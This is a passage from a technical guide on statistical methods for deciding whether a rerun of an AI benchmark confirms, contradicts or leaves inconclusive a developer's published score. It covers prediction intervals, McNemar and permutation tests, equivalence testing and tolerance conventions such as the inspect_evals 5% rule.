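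The prediction interval uses almost the same calculation as the difference test, and the two nearly always agree. For a success rate, they differ only in that the difference test calculates s₂ from the rerun's own result. The evaluator can publish the prediction interval before running anything, so nobody can argue afterwards about which scores would have counted as a contradiction. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derive such intervals for means, correlations and standardised differences, including for replications with a different sample size from the original.

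The interval also shows in advance how much a larger rerun would help. If the evaluator makes 200 attempts instead of 40, the interval narrows to between 14.4% and 45.6%. With unlimited attempts, it would shrink only to the developer's own confidence interval of 15.8% to 44.2%. With these standard errors, a rerun score of 16% therefore could not contradict a report of 12 out of 40, however many attempts the evaluator made.

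Spence and Stanley argue more broadly that researchers expect too much of replications because they underestimate chance. A critical reply, *Realistic Expectations for Replications*, objects that expecting too little is just as bad. Schauer, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2021) support this objection in *An Evaluation of Statistical Methods for Aggregate Patterns of Replication Failure*, where they found that the share of replications inside their prediction intervals can stay high across a wide range of true differences. If every rerun in a series had a true discrepancy of one standard error (about 10 points on the 40-item test), 83% would still fall inside, and an evaluator who saw 83% of reruns "consistent with the original" might not suspect that every report was wrong.

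### How far the rules disagree on the same studies

The best-known comparison comes from psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies, usually with the original materials, and judged the results in several ways. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* later applied similar criteria to 158 effects from 23 papers.

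| Criterion | Psychology | Cancer biology |
|---|---|---|
| Replication significant in the same direction | 36% | 47% |
| Original result inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 25% |
| Replication result inside the original's 95% interval | | 48% |
| Replication result inside the 95% prediction interval | 77% | 61% |
| Successful when both results are pooled | 68% | 63% |
| Replication team judged it a success | 39% | |

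The 77% comes from a reanalysis by Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies*. They objected to media reports that only 36% of the studies had replicated. *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (Simply Statistics, 2015) had already pointed out that many samples were small and the effects modest, so the results should be compared with what a statistician would expect from such replications.

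The 36% and 77% figures are compatible because they use different criteria for success. The average original effect was a correlation of about 0.40, and the typical studies had roughly 56 participants in the original and 70 in the replication. Those numbers give a prediction interval from about 0.07 to 0.66. A replication with a correlation of 0.15 would succeed under the prediction-interval criterion because it falls inside that range, but it would fail under the significance criterion because it is not significantly different from zero.

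Neither figure means much without the rate expected if the original results were right. The replications had an average power of 92%, so the Open Science Collaboration expected about 89 significant results and found 35. For the interval criterion, the expected rate was 78.5% in the 73 studies where it could be calculated, and the observed rate was 41.1%. The expected rate is below 95% for the same reason that a repeat lands inside a reported interval only 83% of the time. For prediction intervals, the expected rate is 95%, so even the observed 77% means that 23% of replications missed, when chance would produce about 5%. All three comparisons show that the replications fell short of the original results, although the headline percentages seem to contradict each other.

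In the cancer project, reversing the interval check raised the success rate from 25% to 48%. With symmetrical intervals, that can happen only if the original studies often had the wider ones, so using the less precise study's interval made agreement look more common.

Hung and Fithian (2019), in *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment*, add that none of the psychology project's main percentages can be taken at face value, because journals mostly publish significant results, which makes the published effects too large on average. After correcting for this selection, they estimated that about 32% of the significant original findings had the direction of the effect wrong. A developer who publishes only its best run introduces the same kind of bias.

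### The National Academies on consistency

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reviewed this evidence and concluded that the choice of criterion can affect the apparent rate of failure and needs justification. It calls a rule that accepts a replication only when both studies are significant "restrictive and unreliable". In one of its examples, the first study has a p-value of 0.049 and the second has 0.051, so the rule counts a failure although the results are nearly identical. With a second p-value of 0.03, the rule would count a success, even though the two results could be further apart.

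Their own principles suit AI reruns well. Researchers should first specify which feature of the result matters, such as its size or whether it exceeds a threshold. The judgement must account for both the distance between the results and their uncertainty. It must also be symmetrical, so that if A replicates B, then B replicates A. The overlap rule and the difference test satisfy symmetry, but the check against the reported interval violates it, as the comparison of 12 with 7 shows.

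The National Academies also suggest setting a high threshold of similarity for "replication" and a low one for "non-replication", with an "indeterminate" zone between them. These categories closely resemble the verdicts of confirmed, contradicted and inconclusive. The National Academies report a concern that judging results by distance and uncertainty would reward researchers for running small studies. The indeterminate zone addresses this concern because researchers gain nothing from a study that can only produce an indeterminate result, and the National Academies note that this may be true of a small second study.

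Even experts can easily confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. The National Academies' table of replication projects describes the 77% figure as a comparison with a confidence interval, but Patil and colleagues used a prediction interval.

### Criteria that need a null value

Statisticians have designed several criteria for replication studies. Most assume that the original study claimed an effect, such as a difference between two groups, and that "no effect" is a meaningful alternative. Some AI results have this form, such as the claim that one model outscores another or that access to a tool raises a score. A claim that a model solves 30% of a test does not, because nobody doubts that the model can solve some of the problems.

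Simonsohn's **small telescopes** method (2015) tests whether the replication is consistent with an effect large enough for the original study to have detected. The researcher finds the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, and declares the replication a failure if its effect is significantly smaller (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025, *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*).

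The method does not work for a plain score with 0% as the null value. A single success disproves a rate of 0%, so a 40-item test has a 33% chance of detecting a true rate of 1%. The rerun then fails only if its score is significantly below 1%. Even a score of 0 out of 40 would pass, because a model with a 1% success rate gets all 40 items wrong 67% of the time.

A multiple-choice test with four options does have a natural null value, the 25% that a model would score by guessing. With 40 questions and a one-sided 5% test, the original evaluation has a 33% chance of detecting a true rate of about 35.5%. A rerun of the same size would fail only with 8 or fewer correct answers, which is below the 10 expected from guessing. A rerun with 200 questions would fail at scores below about 30%. But the calculation uses the original test's size, not its score, so a rerun that found 35% would pass even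 if the developer had reported 95%. The method can show whether a model does better than guessing, but not whether it scores what the developer reported.

Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed the **replication Bayes factor** in 2014. It divides the probability of the rerun's data if the effect is about what the original study found, allowing for that study's uncertainty, by their probability if there is no effect. For a plain score with 0% as the null value, one success in the rerun would make the factor infinite, so it is no more useful for such a score than the small telescopes approach.

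Heyard and colleagues also list an equality-of-effect-size Bayes factor, which does apply here. It compares the hypothesis that both studies have the same true value with the hypothesis that their true values differ. The next table applies it to three pairs of results. The calculation treats attempts as independent and assumes that, if the two rates differ, every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible for each.

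| Report and rerun | Bayes factor in favour of equal rates |
|---|---|
| 12 of 40 and 7 of 40 | 1.9 |
| 300 of 1,000 and 295 of 1,000 | 19 |
| 300 of 1,000 and 175 of 1,000 | Less than one in a million |

Unlike a non-significant p-value, this factor distinguishes weak data from real agreement. For 12 against 7 it is 1.9, close enough to 1 that it barely favours either hypothesis. But the factor depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis allows. If the evaluator assumes instead that discrepancies follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the factor falls to about 0.9, which very slightly favours a difference. The hypothesis of equal rates also requires the rates to be exactly equal, so with enough data a trivial discrepancy would count against it.

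Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, imagines a critic who doubts the original result. The method first calculates how strongly the critic would have to believe that the effect is near zero for the original result to be unconvincing. It then tests whether the replication conflicts with that belief. The **sceptical p-value** is the smallest significance level at which the replication would count as a success.

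When both studies are equally precise, the calculation is short. If z₁ and z₂ are the two results divided by their standard errors, the combined value is

z² = z₁² × z₂² / (z₁² + z₂²)

In Held's example, z₁² is 12.19 and z₂² is 3.99. The ordinary p-values are 0.0005 and 0.046, so both studies are significant. But the combined z² is 3.0, which gives a sceptical p-value of 0.083, so the replication fails at the 5% level. The formula penalises replications whose effects are smaller than the original.

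Held's criterion is strict because it requires both studies to be significant by a comfortable margin. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) calls the ordinary threshold "very stringent" and describes a recalibrated version, which multiplies the combined z by about 1.27. In Held's example this gives a one-sided value of 0.014, which passes at the usual one-sided level of 2.5%. According to Heyard and colleagues, a replication can succeed under the recalibrated version even when one of the studies is not quite significant, provided the effect has not shrunk.

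An evaluator could use the sceptical p-value to check a claim that a new model beats an old one by five points. The method doesn't suit a single model's score, because there is no sensible "no effect" value for a sceptic to assume.

### Simulations and reviews

Several teams have compared these criteria on simulated studies, where researchers know the true effect. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021), in *How best to quantify replication success*, tested seven of them on 40,000 simulated effects, half close to zero and half clearly positive, with replications twice the size of the originals. Bayesian criteria did slightly better than the others. Pooling the original with the replication did slightly better than judging the replication alone, but did worse when journals published only significant originals.

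Later evidence is less favorable to pooling. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2024) used data from two large replication projects and found that pooling performed poorly as a measure of success. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* (Huang, Pawel and colleagues, 2026) compared nine criteria in 648 scenarios in which a human trial follows animal studies, and found that none was best in every scenario. Pooling often indicated success when only one of the two sources had strong evidence. Pooling and the replication Bayes factor both failed to control false positives even when there were no true differences among studies of the same species. The other criteria controlled false positives in that case but became too lenient as such differences grew.

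These rankings are of limited use for checking a score, because all the simulations define success as correctly detecting a nonzero effect. The failure of pooling is still relevant, because a pooled score does not show whether the two runs agree. Scores of 12 and 7 out of 40 pool to 24%, and so do scores of 9 and 10.

Researchers still rely heavily on significance to judge replications. Heyard and colleagues examined 49 large replication projects and found that 32 used agreement in significance as a criterion and 35 compared effect sizes. The introduction to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes agreement in significance as common practice and notes that the expected rate of agreement depends on the power of both studies. It adds that the newer criteria for comparing one original with one replication do not account for true differences among several replications.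 This limitation would matter if three laboratories reran one evaluation on different hardware.

Heyard and colleagues collected 50 measures of reproducibility and concluded that none is best overall, because each is used to answer a different question. They advise researchers to settle the question before choosing a measure. An evaluator checking a published score wants to know whether the rerun's result is practically the same as the reported one. The equivalence test is the measure on their list that fits this question most directly, and it requires the evaluator to decide how large a difference would matter.

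## What do item-by-item results add to a comparison of totals?

An evaluator who has only the totals 12 and 7 must guess the within-item variance v, and the verdict can depend on that guess. If the developer also shares a list of the items the model solved, the evaluator can compare the two runs item by item. Each of the 40 items was solved in both runs, only in the developer's, only in the evaluator's, or in neither. Totals of 12 and 7 mean that five more items were solved only in the developer's run than only in the evaluator's, but both of these counts can be small or large.

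### Each disagreement is a coin toss

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the items on which the two runs disagree. If nothing has changed between the runs, the model has the same probability p of succeeding on a given item in both. The chance that it succeeds in the developer's run and fails in the evaluator's is then p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Each disagreement is therefore equally likely to go either way, however much the items differ in difficulty. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses, one per disagreement, would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did.

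If the developer's run alone solved six items and the evaluator's run alone solved one, the test treats those seven items as fair coin tosses, which have 128 equally likely sequences. Sixteen of those sequences split 6 to 1 or more unevenly in favor of either run, so the p-value is 16/128, or 0.125. The same totals can also come from a 10-to-5 split, which gives a p-value of about 0.30.

| Solved only by developer's run | Solved only by evaluator's run | Solved in both | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
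|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The 6-to-1 split suggests a model that is fairly consistent from run to run. The 10-to-5 split is close to what equally hard items would produce, since two unrelated sets of 12 and 7 items out of 40 share 2.1 items on average. In the fixed-item formula, the two splits correspond to v values of about 0.08 and 0.18. The formula gave a p-value of 0.048 for v = 0.08, but it relies on a normal approximation, and seven disagreements are too few for that.

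No pattern with these totals reaches the 5% level on the exact test, which is known to be too cautious on small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the exact test's false alarm rate across 9,595 scenarios. With 10 to 30 pairs, the rate averaged 0.9% rather than the intended 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 2.1% on those small samples and never exceeded 5% in any scenario. On the 40-item test, the mid-p version would flag only the 5-to-0 split.

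Sometimes the totals nearly determine how the disagreements between two runs split. In the retest by Yang and Wang, Haiku 5.5 went from rejecting 12 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting 17. Only one disk was not rejected in the later run, so the disagreements must have split 5 to 0 or 6 to 1, and the exact p-value is either 0.063 or 0.125.

The coin tosses also have to be independent, and they are not if five of the evaluator's six lost items ran on one machine that crashed. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study, describes a correction by Durkalski and colleagues that treats each related group as one observation. With groups of equal size, the correction squares the overall net loss and divides it by the sum of the groups' squared net losses. For the 6-to-1 split, with five losses in one group and the other two items each in their own, the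 statistic is 25/27 instead of McNemar's 25/7, and the approximate p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.34.

### Detecting a loss of 0.3 points

Item-level results can help considerably on large tests. The Amazon study *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to find out whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. Its version of the test is exact and one-sided. It gives the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many losses as the altered model shows, and it does not test for improvement. This halves the p-value when the altered model scores lower, so the 6-to-1 split would give 0.0625. An evaluator can also use the one-sided version, but must choose the direction before seeing the results. A customer may worry that the true score is lower than reported, while a regulator testing for dangerous capabilities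 may worry that it is higher.

Kübler and colleagues first made four changes to how they ran Llama-3.1 8B that should not affect its answers in theory: they repeated the run, changed the serving software, used one GPU instead of eight, and used an older type of GPU. Across 25,282 items from six benchmarks, between 1.3% and 2.8% of outcomes changed, in almost equal numbers in each direction. In the plain repeat, 163 items went from solved to unsolved and 168 went the other way. All but three of those were in one mathematics benchmark. The test flagged none of the four changes, and the scores moved by at most 0.14 points.

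They then tested compressed versions, including one that stores the model's working memory of the text in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. With this method, the 8B model newly failed 1,241 items and newly passed 1,042, a net loss of 0.79 points with a p-value of 0.00002. Comparing only the totals, as if the runs used separate samples of items, would have given a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

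The same method on Llama-3.3 70B produced the smallest detected loss. The compressed model lost 453 items out of 20,282 and gained 395, a net loss of 0.29 points with a p-value of 0.025. The standard error calculated from the disagreements is 0.14 points, compared with 0.49 from the simple formula. This is the weakest detection, though, because 13 compressed versions were tested. Even if none had lost accuracy, there would be about a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low. The much clearer loss on the 8B model makes a real effect more believable.

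A small evaluation is less sensitive. If the two runs disagree on 20 of 500 items (4%), the one-sided test needs those 20 to split at least 15 to 5. This is a net loss of 10 items, or 2 percentage points.

The number of disagreements alone does not show whether a score has fallen. Another 8-bit version of the 8B model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items, close to the 9.0% for the version that lost 0.79 points. But it got 1,095 items wrong that the original got right and 1,106 right that the original got wrong, so its score barely changed.

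### What dropping the steady items costs

McNemar's test uses only the items that one run solves and the other fails. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to change. For large samples, the strength of the evidence is the net loss divided by the square root of the number of disagreements, and removing items on which the runs agree changes neither number.

One study ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and removed the questions whose outcome never changed. This cut the test nearly in half, but the remaining questions still contained 86% of the disagreements between the original model and one compressed version, and 89% for another.

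Testing only some of the items saves a lot of money for a company that tests many versions of one model, but it is a poor way to check a published score. Suppose the evaluator keeps 14 of the 40 items, including all seven disagreements from the 6-to-1 split. The p-value is still 0.125, but the five-item gap grows from 12.5 to 36 percentage points. The score on those 14 items cannot confirm or contradict a claim of 30% on all 40, and a tolerance band of 5 points no longer has its original meaning.

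If the evaluator restores the original scale by assuming that the dropped items would have come out as before, they assume what the rerun is supposed to check. A broken tool can make a model fail items it always used to solve. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a first success on an item that no earlier run had solved may be the most important result. Ten preliminary runs also cannot prove that an item always gives the same result, since a model with a 90% chance of solving it will succeed all ten times in 35% of cases.

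An evaluator who retests only some of the items has to choose them using runs other than the two being compared. If the evaluator retested only the 12 items that the developer's run solved, no item could be solved in the evaluator's run alone, so even an unchanged model would seem to have got worse. A safer way to save money is to run every item once, use any extra attempts on the items whose results vary, and count each item's average equally in the score.

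### Several attempts at each item

Suppose both parties attempt each item ten times, and each party's ten results on an item are identical. If the evaluator pairs the attempts and pools them, the 6-to-1 split becomes 60 to 10, and the p-value falls from 0.125 to less than one in a billion. Kübler and colleagues warn against this pooling because, they argue, identical repeats add no evidence but can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

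For each item, the proposed alternative averages each party's attempts and takes the difference between the two averages. It then, thousands of times, randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each difference and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed total. In the 6-to-1 example, the two-sided version of this test gives a p-value of 0.125 regardless of how many identical attempts the parties make.

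Whether pooling is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It is a mistake for estimating generalized accuracy, because the two runs differ on only seven items, and a 6-to-1 split in so small a sample is weak evidence about other items of the same type.

For benchmark accuracy, the tiny p-value can be correct. If attempts are independent, an unchanged model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving a given item ten times out of ten for the developer and zero times out of ten for the evaluator. Here that happened on six items, and the reverse happened on a seventh. Something has certainly changed on these items, and a same-setup rerun checks these items. The sign-reversal test is still valid for that purpose, but it discards most of the evidence.

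Pooling does require independent attempts, though, and at temperature zero one laboratory's attempts may be near-copies of one another.

Kübler and colleagues applied their sign-reversal test to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with 24 attempts at each item of a science benchmark and a 30-item mathematics benchmark. A plain rerun scored 0.5 points higher than the original, a difference the test did not flag. They also cut the model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, a change an evaluator could easily make without noticing. The score fell by 7.0 points, and the p-value was the smallest that their 100,000 random reversals could produce.

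### Equal totals from different items

McNemar's test detects a net loss or gain. If as many items change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, its p-value is 1, however many items change. In *CrossProjection*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same 96 questions about architectural drawings twice. It answered 46 correctly in each run, but ten answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports two runs of GPT-5 mini that both scored 52.5% on 278 tasks, although 17.3% of the outcomes changed.

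Neither result is suspicious. Twenty changes in 96 answers imply a v of about 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 predicted by Wang's rule of thumb for a score of 48%. More runs reveal more items whose results change. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a 200-question test of agents that use scientific simulation software, 59% of the questions had mixed results over four runs of GPT-5.1.

Equal totals can hide a real change. Suppose both runs solve 12 of the 40 items, but only six of those items are the same. An unchanged model could produce this result if it had a 50% chance of solving each of 24 items and no chance on the other 16. Two different models could also produce it if each solved its own 12 items every time. One attempt per item from each party cannot separate these explanations. If the evaluator tests the same model again, about 12 results should change under the first explanation and none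 under the second.

A stratified permutation test turns this into a p-value:

1. For each item, take the developer's success rate minus the evaluator's and square it. Add up the squares.
2. Put all the outcomes for an item, from both parties, into one pool. Shuffle them and deal them back, giving each party its original number of attempts. Do this separately for every item.
3. Calculate the sum of squares again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a sum at least as large as the observed one, counting the real data as one of them.

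Squaring the difference between the two parties' results on each item stops gains on some items from cancelling losses on others. Shuffling attempts between the parties only within each item preserves the item's difficulty. If each party made only one attempt per item, shuffling cannot change the sum of the squared differences, so the test has no power.

In the example, one extra run by the evaluator is enough to tell the two steady models apart. On each of the 12 disputed items, the developer's single result differs from both of the evaluator's. If the three results for each item were shuffled at random, this pattern would appear on a given item one time in three, and on all 12 about once in 530,000. Real models are less steady, so an evaluator will usually need more runs, but the developer does not have to rerun anything.

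If the evaluator adds up the plain differences instead of the squares, the same shuffle tests for a change in the total. With one attempt each, this is McNemar's test. (Fagerland and colleagues point out the corresponding link to the Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard method for combining many small tables.)

If the developer claimed 30% and the rerun also gives 30%, the claim may be accurate even when the sum of squares is significant. But a significant result indicates that the two setups differ, so the evaluator should examine the settings and logs. The cause may be harmless. For example, the 8-bit version of Llama with the unchanged score disagreed with the original on 2,201 items, compared with 331 for a plain rerun, so the compression clearly changed which items the model solved.

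*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark items. The median net change in score was 0.7 points, while results on single items moved by 6.8 points on average. Some of that movement may have been ordinary run-to-run noise, so the figures are hard to interpret without a rerun of the unchanged items for comparison.

### When the developer publishes only a total

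Developers rarely need to do extra work to provide item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every run produces them, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the score. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to show that sharing results in a common format is feasible.

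Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software package for comparing evaluations, shows how much precision can be lost when only totals are available. He compared nine models on the 14,042 questions of the knowledge test MMLU. The item-level results were not public, so he had to treat the models' results as independent. The 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a standard error of about 0.37 points and was not significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. If the two models had disagreed on 10% of the questions, item-level results would have reduced the standard error to 0.27 points.

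An evaluator rerunning a test already has the questions and needs only a list of item numbers with the outcome of each attempt. Sharing that list carries little risk of leaking test questions into training data, a common objection to publishing item-level data. For public releases, developers can hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers or delay publication, according to the paper on data releases.

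Dropping every item without a recorded result can bias the comparison, because a model often gives no answer when an item is hard and it runs out of time. The evaluator can calculate the p-value twice, counting the missing results first as successes and then as failures, and treat the rerun as inconclusive if the verdict changes. The two parties' item numbers must also refer to the same versions of the questions.

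If the developer shares only the total, the evaluator can repeat its own run, estimate v from the results and use the fixed-item standard error. This recovers most of what the developer's item-by-item results would add for detecting a change in the total. It does not show which items the developer's model solved, so the evaluator could not distinguish two models that have the same total but solve different items.

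## How can a rerun show agreement within a tolerance band?

Comparing two runs item by item can reveal a change, but finding none does not confirm the reported score, because the runs may have been too small to detect one. To confirm the score, an evaluator can use an equivalence test instead. The evaluator assumes that the true discrepancy is large enough to matter, and confirms the score only if the data reject that assumption.

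Researchers often conclude that there is no effect without testing for equivalence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. In almost all of them, the researchers based that conclusion only on a non-significant result.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. It comes from drug regulation, where makers of generic drugs must show that the body absorbs their version much like the original. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration compared TOST with an older method. That method counted two drugs as equivalent if a test found no significant difference between them and the study would probably have detected a difference of 20%. A very precise study could therefore fail by detecting a trivial difference. With TOST, more precision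 makes it easier to show equivalence when the true difference is small.

For a rerun, the procedure has five steps:

1. Before the rerun, fix the tolerance band, for example from −10 to +10 points.
2. Calculate the discrepancy d and its standard error s.
3. Assume that the true discrepancy is −10, and test whether d is surprisingly far above it. At the 5% level, (d + 10)/s has to exceed 1.645.
4. Assume that the true discrepancy is +10, and test whether d is surprisingly far below it. Now (10 − d)/s has to exceed 1.645.
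5. Confirm the report only if both tests succeed. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure.

For a reported score of 12 out of 40 and a rerun score of 7 out of 40, d is −12.5 points and s is 9.4 by the simple formula. The test against +10 gives a ratio of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.008, so the data rule out a rise of 10 points or more. The test against −10 gives a ratio of −0.27 and a p-value of 0.61, so the data do not rule out a drop of 10 points or more, and the rerun does not confirm the report.

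Each test can use a 5% threshold, even though running two tests usually calls for a stricter one. Both tests must succeed to confirm a report, and the true discrepancy cannot be both below −10 and above +10, so the chance of confirming a report whose true discrepancy is outside the band is at most 5%.

An evaluator can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the discrepancy. If the whole interval lies inside the band, both tests succeed. If it lies entirely outside the band, the rerun contradicts the report. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate. A 95% interval, as in the first calculations, is stricter and lowers that rate to 2.5%.

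For 12 against 7, the 90% interval runs from −27.9 to +2.9 points. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes values both inside the ±10 band and far below it. Treating the items as fixed, with a within-item variance v of 0.08, narrows the interval to between −22.9 and −2.1, but the result is still inconclusive.

TOST also removes the advantage that a difference test gives to a rerun with too few attempts. Such a rerun produces a confidence interval too wide to fit inside the tolerance band, so the reported score stays unconfirmed.

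### A difference can be significant and still negligible

Lakens describes four combinations of results from a difference test and an equivalence test. A rerun can be equivalent, significantly different, both, or neither. The following table relates these combinations to the three verdicts, using a band of ±5 points and the simple standard error.

| Report and rerun | 90% interval for the discrepancy | Significant difference at 5%? | Verdict |
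|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 295 of 1,000 | −3.9 to +2.9 | No | Confirmed |
| 3,000 and 2,850 of 10,000 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Confirmed |
| 300 and 175 of 1,000 | −15.6 to −9.4 | Yes | Contradicted |
| 300 and 250 of 1,000 | −8.3 to −1.7 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 12 and 7 of 40 | −27.9 to +2.9 | No | Inconclusive |

In the second row, the evaluator has good evidence both that the score really fell and that it fell by less than 5 points. The compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B in the Amazon study is a real example. Its loss of 0.79 points was highly significant, but the item-level results give a 90% interval of −1.1 to −0.5. A customer who tolerates a 2-point difference could regard the two versions as equivalent.

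The fourth row shows that a statistically significant difference is not enough to contradict a report. The score almost certainly fell, but the true drop could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

Microsoft researchers Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) obtained all three verdicts in one study, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They had models turn written rules for customer-service centres into executable workflows, and wanted to show that a cheaper model with their new method matched a stronger model without it. They set a band of ±5 points in advance and compared results on the same 635 rules.

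| Comparison | Difference in points | 90% interval | Verdict with ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with the method, GPT-5.2 without | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | Inside the band |
| GPT-5.3-chat with the method, Opus 4.6 without | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.5 | Inconclusive |
| GPT-4.1 at its best, GPT-5.2 without | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | Inconclusive, by a tenth of a point |
| GPT-4.1 at its best, Opus 4.6 without | −12.6 | −15.9 to −9.3 | Outside the band |

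Comparing GPT-5.3-chat with Opus 4.6 gives a McNemar p-value of 0.067. From this test alone, one could report that the two "did not differ significantly", although the data allow a gap of more than 6 points. Iyer and colleagues instead call the result near-parity.

The study generated each model's answers only once, at temperature zero, and acknowledges that its intervals do not cover variation between generations. This omission matters more for checking a published score, where variation between runs is the main source of noise, than for comparing models on similar rules.

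### The 5% rule of inspect_evals

Whether a rerun agrees with the reported score depends heavily on the width of the band. An evaluator could base the width on a convention, measured noise, the decision that the score informs, or a rule from another field.

The clearest convention in AI evaluation comes from inspect_evals, an open collection of ready-made evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that its maintainers checked new code by running frontier models on part of each evaluation and requiring the results to match reference results "within +/-5% deviation". Any larger deviation had to be investigated. Contributors were supposed to run the full set of items when possible, but because of cost they often used random subsets, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data.

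The paper does not specify whether 5% means percentage points or a share of the reference score. The difference hardly matters at a score of 90%, where the band is 85% to 95% in percentage points and 85.5% to 94.5% as a share. At 30%, the band is 25% to 35% in percentage points and 28.5% to 31.5% as a share, which is less than a third as wide. A later template from the project, Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report*, lists the plain difference in accuracy, so percentage points are the more natural reading, though the earlier rule may have meant a share.

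Either way, the rule compares the observed discrepancy with the band and ignores the interval around it. On 40 items with v = 1/6 (success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1) and one attempt per item on each side, the standard error of the discrepancy is 9.1 points. By the bell-curve approximation, two honest runs then differ by more than 5 points about 58% of the time. (Scores on 40 items can only change in steps of 2.5 points. Allowing for this, about 49% of honest pairs differ by more than 5 points and another 19% by exactly 5.)

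Subsets of larger tests have the same problem. Suppose the reference score is 30% from one run on 500 items, with a v of 0.11 and a between-item variance of 0.10. If the contributor runs a random 50 of those items, the standard error of the discrepancy is 6.5 points, and about 44% of faithful copies fall outside ±5 points. With 100 items, about 28% do. Many faulty copies also pass. If a bug lowers the true score by 10 points, about 21% of reruns on 50 items and 14% on 100 items still fall inside the band.

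Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases. They also say that deviations were fairly common and blame developers who do not publish exact settings such as the temperature. On these figures, chance alone would have caused many of the deviations.

The rule is still reasonable as a prompt to look for bugs. A false alarm takes someone an hour or two to check in the logs, which the reviewers read anyway. The rule is much weaker as grounds for announcing that a developer's score has or has not been confirmed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) treats whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice as an open research question.

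The 5% rule seems to have lapsed with the review process it belonged to. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the project no longer accepts code for new evaluations or enforces its old quality checklist. The guide tells contributors to compare their results with reference results and document any discrepancies and their causes, but it sets no numerical limit. An older page, Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, tells them to document "acceptable discrepancies" but doesn't define "acceptable". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (November 23, 2026), the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains the collection and takes code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who suspects a fault can upload logs that demonstrate it.

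The newer template has a table for each score, the reference score, the difference and the standard error, but sets no pass mark. It also caps spending at $5 per model, with a minimum of 20 items when the full set would cost more. In its sample table, a model scores 60% on 100 items against a reference of 58%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. Even if the reference were exact, the 90% interval for the difference would run from −6.1 to +10.1 points, too wide to confirm agreement within 5 points.

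Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise, but elsewhere it sets the limit at one. Under Wang's rule of thumb for v, a limit of two would flag about 5% of honest reruns, and a limit of one about 32%. Neither limit is a tolerance band, because both widen as the test gets smaller. In the page's illustrative example, the standard error is 6.1 points, so a gap of 12 points would count as noise under the two-standard-error limit.

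### Bands based on measured noise

Laboratories that test materials, food or fuel have long had to decide whether two measurements agree. Their main standard for this is ISO 5725, which defines a repeatability limit and a reproducibility limit, each about 2.8 times the corresponding standard deviation.

The repeatability limit applies to two results from one laboratory that used the same method, operator and equipment within a short time. Each result has its own random error, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of one result. 95% of differences should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the difference, so the limit is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, times the standard deviation of one result. ISO rounds this factor to 2.8.

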